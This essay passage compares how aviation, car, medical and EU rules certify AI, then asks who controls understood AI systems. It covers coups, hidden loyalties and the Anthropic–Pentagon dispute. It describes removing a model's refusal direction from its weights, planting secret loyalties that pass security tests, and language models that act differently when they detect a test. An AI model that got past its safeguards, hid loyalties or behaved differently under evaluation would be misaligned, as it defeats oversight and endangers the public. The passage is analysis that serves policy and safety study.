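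Software can meet its requirements and still cause a crash, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software working as specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

### How one test can cover a whole network

The code that runs a neural network is a short loop, and it is the same whatever the network has learned:

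```
for each neuron:
    total  = bias + sum of (weight × input)
    output = max(0, total)
```

Any input runs every line of the network's code. In a network with hundreds of neurons, some totals will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same input also exercises both outcomes of the last line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage this way. If the network had learned to stay silent on flight 999, coverage would still be 100 per cent, because that behaviour would be in the weights and not in a line of its own.

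Tracing fails for the same reason. Developers can trace the loop to a requirement to multiply and add, but they cannot trace a weight of 0.037 to any requirement about landing gear. They could try a finer measure of test coverage, such as counting which combinations of neurons their tests activate, but even the small ACAS Xu networks have about 10⁹⁰ such combinations.

The committee writing new rules for this problem, run by the American and European aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, reached the same view in 2021. Its later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast software "done by humans for humans" with a model whose detailed design comes from a machine and is not directly understandable.

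### Europe's answer is to check the learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses what it calls learning assurance in place of the missing trace. The applicant must give good evidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the finished network meets its requirements, handles new inputs, and tolerates small disturbances.

Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with a company that develops AI for aircraft, stretches this into a W by adding steps for data and training. For a camera system that finds the runway, the process might go like this:

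1. The developers write requirements for the network and declare its operational design domain, the conditions it has to handle. These might be daylight, dry weather and at least 5 kilometres of visibility.
2. They collect images that represent those conditions, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. They train the network and measure its performance on images it has not seen.
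4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by rounding its weights, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. They test the converted network against the requirements, and check the data and the training process again, independently.

The declared conditions partly take the place of tracing. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, says the agency treats them as a "proxy" for tracing. The essay explains that an engineer who cannot say which rule produced an output can at least say that it occurred under conditions the system was built to handle.

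To support that claim, EASA asks for evidence that the tests leave no dangerous gaps in the declared conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that the agency suggests dividing the conditions into boxes and checking each one. Five quantities, such as distance, height and brightness, with ten ranges for each, give 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes, which a simulator can manage, but 12 quantities give a trillion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, and cites this as a reason for research into formal proofs about networks.

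EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in tests. One standard limit, which holds with probability 1 − δ for n independent tests, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.012. If the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft's camera will encounter, a network that was wrong on 1 per cent of them would be wrong on at most about 2.2 per cent of images in service. That error rate might be acceptable for a system that advises a pilot who can see the runway, but it is far too high for one that lands the aircraft alone.

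### Why networks cannot yet do the most critical jobs

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned component at level A or B. The network must also be trained on labelled examples before entering service, and it may not keep learning in flight. Developers cannot avoid the limit by describing the network as a small part of a larger system, because the network needs the full evidence required for the level of its function.

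EASA's reasons are the lack of experience with such systems and of accepted methods for checking them. Flight testing alone is also an impractical way to show that such a system is safe enough. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, gives as less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, a single aircraft would need to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to show this.

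Nobody measures the failure rate of hand-written software to that standard either. Under DO-178C, regulators accept careful development in place of a measured failure rate, on the assumption that software built this way rarely contains dangerous errors. The safety record of airliners strongly supports that assumption but doesn't prove it. Regulators exclude networks from the top two levels because they have decades of experience with evidence from careful development and almost none with the kind of evidence available for networks, not because they have found that networks fail more often.

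EASA began to turn its guidance into law in November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. It covers AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. 120magl lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in operation
- combinations of learned and symbolic AI that have a high impact on safety
- AI tools that check other systems without independent human checks

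The first of these would be looser than the earlier ban on both level A and level B. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its replies. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Under EASA's less strict guidance, developers need enough technical insight to find and explain faults, and pilots need enough information to know when to trust an output. If full insight into the network isn't possible, the applicant may add other safety measures.

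### How the 2026 draft treats symbolic AI

In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance for comment that adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and advanced automation that a person may monitor remotely or not at all. Symbolic AI reasons from explicit facts and rules, so it is the most obvious example in aviation of AI built from readable parts.

The draft requires more checks for a readable rule base than for ordinary code. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, this is because a traditional program follows rules that people wrote into the code and can trace completely, while a symbolic system has an engine that combines its rules to reach conclusions of its own. The stored knowledge must be correct, complete and representative, much as the training data of a learned system must be. Symbolic and learned systems must both follow the W-shaped process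 and stay within declared conditions.

This caution is justified because two sensible rules may produce a bad result together. A system that advises pilots where to divert might use rules that mention 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a runway is open. A person could read every rule in an afternoon, but there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible combinations of facts. Wentworth described this problem of readable parts in an unreadable whole.

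A symbolic system should still pass more easily. An expert can correct a false rule directly, whereas a developer usually has to retrain and retest a faulty network. A solver can also search all trillion combinations for one in which the system recommends a closed runway, and for rules of this kind it will often finish quickly. In the 2024 version of its guidance, EASA said that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI. It gave no numbers and said that learned systems were still more common, but this is some evidence that strict rules favour designed components even when they don't mention them.

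The draft also suggests that a company may be able to use an assurance level one step lower than normal if it can demonstrate that an AI makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. Regulators have traditionally asked only what happens when a part fails, whereas this approach would accept weaker evidence about the part in return for greater overall safety. That is defensible if the benefit is real, for example when a network spots other aircraft that pilots miss. But the evidence for the benefit would itself be statistical, and it would have to come from the conditions in which the network will fly.

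### The American route and a network that suggests altitudes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. When existing rules don't fit a new technology, the FAA and the applicant use an "issue paper" to agree on what evidence will count. In its 2024 plan for AI, the agency favours starting with low-risk uses. The plan distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and only learned AI is eligible at first.

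The main example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics. The function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Collins used a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needed a lot of computing, much as the designers of ACAS Xu replaced their table. The function is at level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion.

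Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence the company had to supply. Collins explained the network's architecture, purpose and intended operating conditions. It described the training data, how it collected and prepared them, and the training tools and settings. It also submitted test results showing that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for the function.

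The case shows that a neural network can go through an existing approval process, but it was unusually easy. A conventional algorithm for the task already existed, so Collins could in principle compute the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. No such reference exists for a network that detects runways in fog. Level D also requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from code to requirements, so Collins did not have to address these two demands, which a network cannot meet.

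In later meetings, the FAA listed the properties of a trained network that it expects applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate. They include the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, the network's behaviour outside its declared conditions, and its sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. These are all properties of the finished network, and a solver could prove some of them for a small network. For example, if one extra knot of wind should never change the suggested altitude by more than 1,000 feet, a proof could cover every wind speed in the declared range. The FAA doesn't ask for formal verification, but its approach leaves more room for it than a list of development steps would.

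### A joint standard that is still a draft

Aircraft cross borders, so manufacturers want one set of rules. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but it has not done so. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and shows another meeting scheduled for 7 December.

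The first vote on the American side alone produced about 1,800 comments. The August 2025 draft covered only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and only up to level C. The committee had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until a second edition.

According to the committee's slides, the standard will treat "safety in ML" as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer sets an acceptable error rate, shows that the network stays below it, and designs the rest of the aircraft to tolerate the remaining errors, without having to explain how the network works inside.

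Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft because it concentrates more on how developers build a network than on what the finished network does. This is also a fair criticism of DO-178C. But an inspector who doubts the development process for written software can read the resulting code. Even careful training produces weights instead, which give the inspector much less to check.

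### Cars reward a designed safety monitor

The car industry's main standard for electronics, ISO 26262, resembles DO-178C. It grades functions from A to D, with D the strictest, and calls for traceable requirements and tests that cover the code. At the two strictest grades, it recommends formal verification but does not require it. The standard assumes that people wrote the software, so it suits neural networks poorly, for the same reasons as in aviation.

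ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills the gap. According to the safety consultancy exida (2025), its chapters cover safety requirements for AI, data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. Another covers the choice of AI technology and the architecture around it, so a developer should be able to defend the decision to use a network. But the document mostly specifies different evidence for learned components and does not favour designed ones.

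The older standard creates a stronger incentive through a rule called decomposition. When two independent parts can each satisfy a safety requirement, the developer may divide the required evidence between them. The developer can even assign a grade D requirement entirely to one part, so that the other needs only ordinary quality control. Suppose a network steers a delivery vehicle, and a short hand-written program brakes whenever radar shows an object within stopping distance. If the program meets grade D by itself, and no single fault can disable both, the network needs far less evidence.

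This is essentially the gatekeeper design from the British programme, and here a designed component saves the developer money. In aviation, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly suggests pairing machine learning with safety monitors, built by traditional techniques, that limit what the whole system can do. The advantage of a designed component disappears when the network is the only part that can do the job. A radar program can detect that something is ahead, but it may be unable to tell a plastic bag from a child, and a car that braked for every bag would cause accidents.

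These standards also vary in how binding they are. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to follow either standard.

### Medical regulators ask mainly whether a device works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which look for signs of disease in scans. Their makers have to document how they developed the software, but the main evidence is how well it performs on patients' data. A maker might show that its software finds 95 per cent of the bleeds that a panel of radiologists found. The FDA has long accepted this kind of evidence for drugs, including some that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

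The FDA's main concession to learned software is to let companies get updates approved in advance. A company can improve a network by retraining it, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new review. Under a 2022 law, the company can submit a change-control plan with its original application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. The maker of the bleed detector, for example, could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release an update only if it still finds at least 95 per cent of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release updates that satisfy it without another review.

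Such plans make it easier to keep a grown system up to date without giving designed systems any advantage. Medical regulators elsewhere have similar priorities. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, builds on earlier principles that stress data quality, transparency and performance evaluation.

In one area, American law regulates software less if its users can understand it. Since 2016, software that advises doctors has fallen outside the FDA's rules for devices if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that applies a published dosing formula and shows its calculations may qualify, but a neural network that produces a risk score with no usable explanation does not. Software that analyses medical scans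 can't qualify, however easy it is to understand, so the exemption excludes the uses where neural networks have done best.

For most medical software, a proof could not replace clinical evidence. A proof could show that an insulin pump never delivers more than its programmed limit, but only data from patients can show that the limit is right.

### The EU AI Act asks for outputs people can interpret

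The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. Those it calls high-risk, such as systems for selecting job applicants, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. For aviation, the Act leaves it to EASA to add these requirements to aviation rules. EASA describes its November 2025 proposal as a response to that instruction.

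The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A company could meet this requirement by explaining what a score of 0.8 means, how often such scores are wrong, and for which groups of people the system is less accurate. The documentation must also describe the system's general logic and main design choices, but the Act does not require anyone to know what the weights do.

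Designed software benefits most from the Act's definition of AI. A system counts as AI if it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and according to the Act's introduction, the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people. A bank that scores loans with a fixed table written by its staff may therefore avoid all the requirements for AI, while a bank that trains a network for the same job has to meet them. This difference does not depend on which method is fairer or more accurate.

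The wording could be read either way on whether vericoded programs count as ordinary software. If an AI writes a fixed loan-scoring program and a proof that it meets the bank's specification, the program infers no more than the staff's table does, but people did not define all its rules. Regulators could remove a burden on verified software by making clear that a fixed program with a human-approved specification counts as ordinary software, even if an AI wrote it.

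### When regulators require understanding

In aviation, the rules depend on the software's assurance level. At levels A and B, developers must currently use software that people can trace line by line, because no agreed alternative exists. At levels C and D, European guidance and the draft joint standard accept evidence about data and performance instead of an explanation of how the network works. Cars and medical devices have no comparable ban on learned components in critical roles, although the rules on decomposition and on advice to doctors favor readable software.

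Supporters of designed AI can fairly cite levels A and B as a precedent, because the regulator of one of the safest forms of transport does not accept good test results alone when a failure could destroy an aircraft. But the precedent is for traceable software, and Tegmark and Omohundro want verified software. Software can have one property without the other. Under DO-178C, a proof about unreadable code could replace some tests, but the developer would still have to trace the code to detailed requirements, and might be unable to. A clearly written program that passed all its tests could be certified without a proof, even if it contained a rare error like the one in Java's search routine.

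The exclusion of networks is also explicitly provisional, and EASA intends to revisit it as methods improve. Its draft on advanced automation shows the direction it is taking. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share tasks with people or act alone under supervision, and none until 2050 for those that people cannot override. If networks do reach level A, it will probably be because someone has proved enough about them or surrounded them with verified checks. Better statistics alone could not get them there, because the testing would take billions of hours.

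### Little of this fits a model with no bounded task

Learning assurance depends on the declared conditions. They determine which data are representative, which tests cover the domain, and when the system should hand over to something else. A general-purpose chatbot has no such conditions, because its users may ask it for a poem, a diagnosis or a computer program. Nobody can say what a representative set of requests would be, or divide the possible requests into boxes and check each one. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft says that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

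The draft allows large language models in limited roles. An airline might use one to sort maintenance reports into 50 categories, and could test it on past reports that engineers had sorted. Approval would cover the model only for that job. This approach fits Drexler's picture of separate services with narrow tasks, and it would work for general-purpose models in other industries whenever a company can enforce the limits of the job with ordinary software.

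The AI Act instead requires developers of the general models themselves to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test them against adversaries, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties apply whether or not anyone understands the model, and they don't require developers to demonstrate a set level of safety before release.

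A more basic difficulty is that aviation's methods assume a network behaves in tests as it will in service. That is reasonable for a runway detector, which cannot detect that it is being tested. Language models often recognize tests, and some then behave differently. Attackers are another problem, and the first edition of the joint standard does not cover information security.

Some of aviation's practices would still apply to a model without a bounded task or an explanation of its weights. A developer can freeze a model before release, treat every update as a change that needs new evidence, and demand more evidence where a failure would be worse.

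The most useful rule for vericoding comes from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It said that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. If someone relies on the output without such checks, the tool itself needs evidence to match the risk. Under this rule, an AI that writes flight software could be completely opaque, as long as every program went through a complete check. A small proof checker could do much of that work, and a regulator could realistically assess its few hundred or few thousand lines of code, but not the AI. People would still have to review the specification and trace the finished code to it, so the AI would need to write programs that engineers can read and that it can prove correct.

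## Safe for everyone, or only controllable by its holder

A machine can check that a program meets its specification, and a regulator can review the specification, but neither step protects the public if the people who approve the specification want to hurt someone. A system can be called "safe" in two senses. It is controllable if it never acts against the intentions of its holder, the person, company or state that instructs it and can alter it, and it is safe for everyone if it doesn't harm other people, whatever its holder intends.

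A car with good brakes and accurate steering is controllable, but a driver can deliberately run someone over with it. An alcohol lock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, makes the car safer for everyone and slightly less controllable. But an owner who knows how the lock works can disconnect it.

| | The holder means well | The holder means harm |
|---|---|---|
| People fully understand the system | It does what the holder wants, and harm comes only from the holder's own mistakes | It does what the holder wants, and other people suffer |
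| Nobody understands the system | It may do harm that nobody intended | It may do the harm, refuse, or do something else entirely |

Full understanding makes a system controllable, because the holder can find and correct anything unwanted. This clearly benefits everyone if the holder means well, but it also lets a holder who means harm make the system help reliably when it otherwise might not.

### How understanding could concentrate power

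The worry about designed AI in the wrong hands has five steps:

1. People who understand a system can edit its behaviour.
2. The holder decides which edits to make.
3. The holder can therefore remove refusals and built-in limits without damaging anything else.
4. A system that never refuses can replace people who might.
5. Power then passes to whoever holds the system.

The first step is obvious for readable code. A program might contain these lines:

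```
if action in forbidden_actions:
    refuse()
```

Anyone who can edit the program's file can delete its safeguards, and the rest of the program will work as before. Safeguards in trained models are only slightly harder to remove. In 2024 Andy Arditi and other researchers studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended mostly on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they subtracted that direction, as in Goodfire's pirate example, the models complied with most harmful requests, and their other abilities barely changed. The subtraction works here because no further training rebuilds what it removes.

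Opacity is therefore weak protection once someone has a copy of the weights. A grown model might have a second way of refusing, like the backup route in Somani's model, that its holder discovers only when relying on the model to comply. Full understanding would let the holder rule that out in advance.

The second step holds only if the same party both instructs and alters the model. A company that rents out a model over the internet can still alter it, while its customers can only instruct it. The company and its customers can then obstruct each other, which is a modest safeguard.

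As for the last two steps, seizing a country has so far required many people to cooperate. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, commandos from the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
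- Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

Suppose that a plot needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

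If 20 copies of one AI model replace the people a plot depends on, and the copies either all obey or all refuse, the chance that they all obey rises to 0.9. If the plotters understand the model completely, they can make sure beforehand that it will obey, and the chance is 1. These numbers are invented, and a real plot might survive a few refusals. But most of the danger seems to come from replacing many independent people with copies of one system, and understanding the system seems to add less.

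Understanding how AI systems work also affects the three routes differently. It helps leaders who want openly loyal systems, makes it harder for developers to hide a loyalty, and has little effect on who has access to the best AI.

A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' article points out that people plotting to seize power with an AI would have to trust it to do so, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI might therefore keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but fully understanding the AI would remove it.

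### An order to cancel an election

Suppose a national election office runs on a fully understood AI system that keeps the voter lists and sends instructions to 5,000 polling stations. Its specification lets it change an election's date only on an order carrying the supreme court's digital signature, and engineers have proved that the program obeys this rule.

Three weeks before a vote the government expects to lose, the interior minister orders the system to cancel the vote. The program rejects the order because it lacks the court's signature, so the minister tells the engineers to change the rule. They replace the court's key with the minister's in the specification, change the matching line of code, and have an AI redo the proof. The proof checker accepts the new proof because the program meets its new specification. The minister repeats the order, and the system sends 5,000 polling stations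 instructions to stay closed.

No part of the system malfunctioned. The program had a valid proof before and after the edit, and it ended up doing what its holder wanted. The engineers could have refused to make the edit, as the Alpha commandos refused to attack, but the minister could have had an AI make it instead.

A rule that nobody may ever move an election would also cause problems. New York City, for example, postponed its 11 September 2001 primary for two weeks because of that day's attacks. Somebody therefore needs the power to change the date or the rule, and the public's safety depends on who holds that power.

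### Proofs that outsiders can check

The election office could publish its specification, program and proof. Opposition parties and journalists could then check them and would see that the minister's key had replaced the court's. No one would control the checker, because everyone could have a copy, and anyone who distrusted it could write their own.

But the proof covers the published program, and the minister controls the computers, so outsiders also need evidence that those computers run that program. A chip can sign a report of what it is running, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the chip's signing key.

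Armies and intelligence agencies will not publish their programs. For such cases, Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agency could keep a program secret and still prove that the program meets a public rule against searching citizens' messages. However, the agency could also run a second program without telling anyone.

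Publication is most useful as a warning. Opposition parties would learn about the changed rule before the vote, and the minister could not blame a computer fault. The parties would still need courts, protests or a disobedient civil service to get the polling stations open.

### Reading a system for hidden loyalties

A system with a secret loyalty might obey anyone who types a certain phrase. Testers can't try every possible phrase, but someone reading a designed program could find the line that treats that phrase differently. A solver could also search for any input that gives one user powers the specification denies to others. This is an advantage of designed AI over grown AI, in which the same loyalty might be spread over millions of weights.

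Auditors who report to a company's chief executive are the wrong people to look for a hidden loyalty that the chief executive ordered. Auditors who read only the source code may also miss it. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. Outside auditors therefore need access to the machine code and the tools that produced it.

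An audit for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong with the minister's system, because its loyalty to the minister is written into the specification.

### Chips that refuse unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro make a more ambitious proposal, to use provable contracts to stop powerful chips from running forbidden programs. They claim this can "eliminate misuse", because no user can get a system to do something it provably cannot do. Criminals could download an open model, but the hardware would not run any version that broke the rules.

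A provable contract stops the minister only if the minister cannot rewrite it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add provable meta-contracts, which are rules for changing other rules and, like the contracts themselves, are enforced by hardware. A meta-contract might define a voting procedure, or require that every contract obey local law.

Suppose that changing the election rule takes digital signatures from five of nine institutions, such as courts, parties and universities. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving in to the minister, the chance that at least five do is

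Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.02, for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k institutions out of nine. That is 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single keyholder. But if the minister appoints the heads of all nine, they may give in together, and the chance goes back towards 20 per cent.

Keyholders share control of the checker with the chips' designers and manufacturers, who may have to take orders from a government. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that erase a chip's keys when anyone tampers with it. These sensors could defeat a thief, but they would not stop a state from having its own chips made without the contract.

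The paper also calls for a single global standard for all sufficiently powerful hardware. The standard would restrain criminals and most companies, but whoever could change it would decide what every powerful computer in the world may do. No official today has that much power. The paper itself warns that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

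Researchers also disagree about whether people should take part in each decision. Omohundro argues that people are too slow to supervise AGI and that an AGI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them, so they should instead define the rules in advance and let machines enforce them. Davidson and colleagues fear the loss of human involvement. An election worker who might take a bribe might also refuse to close a polling station, and automatic enforcement removes both possibilities. For a step as drastic as cancelling an election, a system could require both a valid proof and the consent of people in several places. The order would then be blocked even if one safeguard failed.

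### Letting the public set the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro say society should agree on the safety standards AI must meet. Omohundro suggests that organizations such as NIST, the American standards agency, could write contracts for security and correctness that many users share. That is a sensible way to specify a secure login, but a poor way to restrain an American president, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints. Rules meant to bind a government must be written by people it cannot dismiss, and changing those rules must require more than a bare majority.

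Ordinary people can help write the principles an AI is trained on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This showed that a developer can use principles produced by a public process, but it gave the public no control over the checker, because Anthropic turned the votes into training material and was free to ignore them.

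Formal specifications make this harder. Voters could approve the sentence "only the supreme court may postpone an election", but few could read its translation into Lean, so the translators would have considerable power. Rival parties could each hire their own translators and use a solver to look for cases where the versions differ.

Even a fair vote mainly protects the people who take part. A country's citizens might forbid their army's AI from spying on them but let it do anything to foreigners.

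### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A conflict over who may limit an AI system's uses reached the American courts in 2026. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

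In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and announced that he would apply the label. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

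Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

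A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel label by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one case, the federal disease-control agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to correct the problem. The majority added that a disagreement about a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court had noted that before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

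On free speech, the majority found that Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk because it refused a contract term, not because of its opinions, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the law did not authorize the Pentagon's action. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

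Fully understanding Claude would have settled part of this dispute. A Pentagon memorandum warned of hidden biases or back doors, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". If the Pentagon's engineers could have read the whole system, they could have looked for back doors themselves. Both sides could also have had better evidence about whether Claude was fit to control weapons.

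Understanding how an AI system works would not have settled who decides how it is used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Better engineering would not have removed the concern about surveillance either, because a more reliable system could be used to watch people more effectively.

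Anthropic could enforce its two limits only by withholding the product or going to court. If provable contracts had built those limits into the hardware, and only Anthropic could change them, the company would have had the veto that Hegseth accused it of wanting. An Under Secretary had already complained that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. The D.C. Circuit treated much weaker restrictions as support for the label, so a company that builds in limits its government cannot remove probably risks losing the government as a customer. A limit set by Congress, with keys that neither the company nor the Pentagon holds, would answer Thayer's objection better, but it would require legislation.

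### Whether an AI should have values of its own

If no institution can be trusted with the checker, an AI might have to act as a check itself, as the Alpha commandos did. Anthropic partly takes this view. It trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the D.C. Circuit. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In the election office, a system with such values might refuse the minister's order even after the engineers had deleted the written rule.

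The danger is that a model's values are wrong and nobody can tell. If training can spread a commitment to democracy through billions of weights, where a minister cannot easily find it, it can also spread a mistaken or hostile aim that is just as hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an aim to be fatal in a superhuman system. Even a mild error would have wide effects, because every copy of the model would share it. A model that mistook the postponement of New York's 2001 primary election for a seizure of power would have refused to help at every polling station in the city.

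Today's opaque values also give less protection than their supporters might hope. Arditi's subtraction took only minutes of computing, so a minister with the weights and a few skilled engineers could probably remove the refusals. An honest official without those engineers would still face unpredictable refusals.

The danger of an AI acting on its own values depends largely on what it is allowed to do. If it can only refuse tasks, a mistake leaves work undone, and people can usually do that work another way. If it may also lock the minister out or take over the polling stations, the same mistake could overthrow a legitimate government. Similarly, a soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order but gains no right to take command. Refusing can still cause harm, for example when a missile-defence system refuses to fire, so the list of things an AI refuses on principle should be short and limited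 to extreme acts.

Designers can write such a list as readable rules, prove that the system follows them, and give the keys to institutions that the holder does not control. The holder would then know in advance what the system will refuse, and could not secretly delete a rule. For the cases the rules miss, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the imagined coup needed four unrelated models, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all four would obey would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is lower than the 90 per cent for copies of a single model, but still far above the 12 per cent for 20 human commanders. A government that wants to keep the protection offered by human refusal therefore also has to keep people in the jobs that a coup would need.

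## Whether the aim is worth the capability gains it would bring

An engineer who understands an AI system well enough to remove its refusals may also be able to find the steps that waste computing power. Understanding helps people improve AI as well as control it, and developers who ignore safety can use the improvements too. Even if everyone agreed on who should hold designed AI, research into it could therefore do harm by speeding up the development of AI that nobody understands.

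### The adoption dilemma

Suppose a laboratory works out how language models store facts and uses this to build a model with interpretable parts. If the model performs no better than other models, few developers will switch to it, so it will protect few people. If it performs better, a careless developer can copy whatever made it better and leave out the interpretable parts.

A commenter on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) hopes for a "negative alignment tax", meaning that safer systems would also progress faster than others. The commenter adds that safety researchers would then lead the capabilities race and bear the responsibility that comes with it.

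The dilemma is weaker when a gain depends on the safety feature. For example, if a proof shows that a program never reads outside its own memory, the program can skip the usual memory checks and run faster. A rival who drops the proof has to put the checks back or risk a crash. Gains from understanding a network are easier to separate from the safety feature. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) expect that developers would quickly modify a more efficient, more readable architecture by trial and error, making it less readable again.

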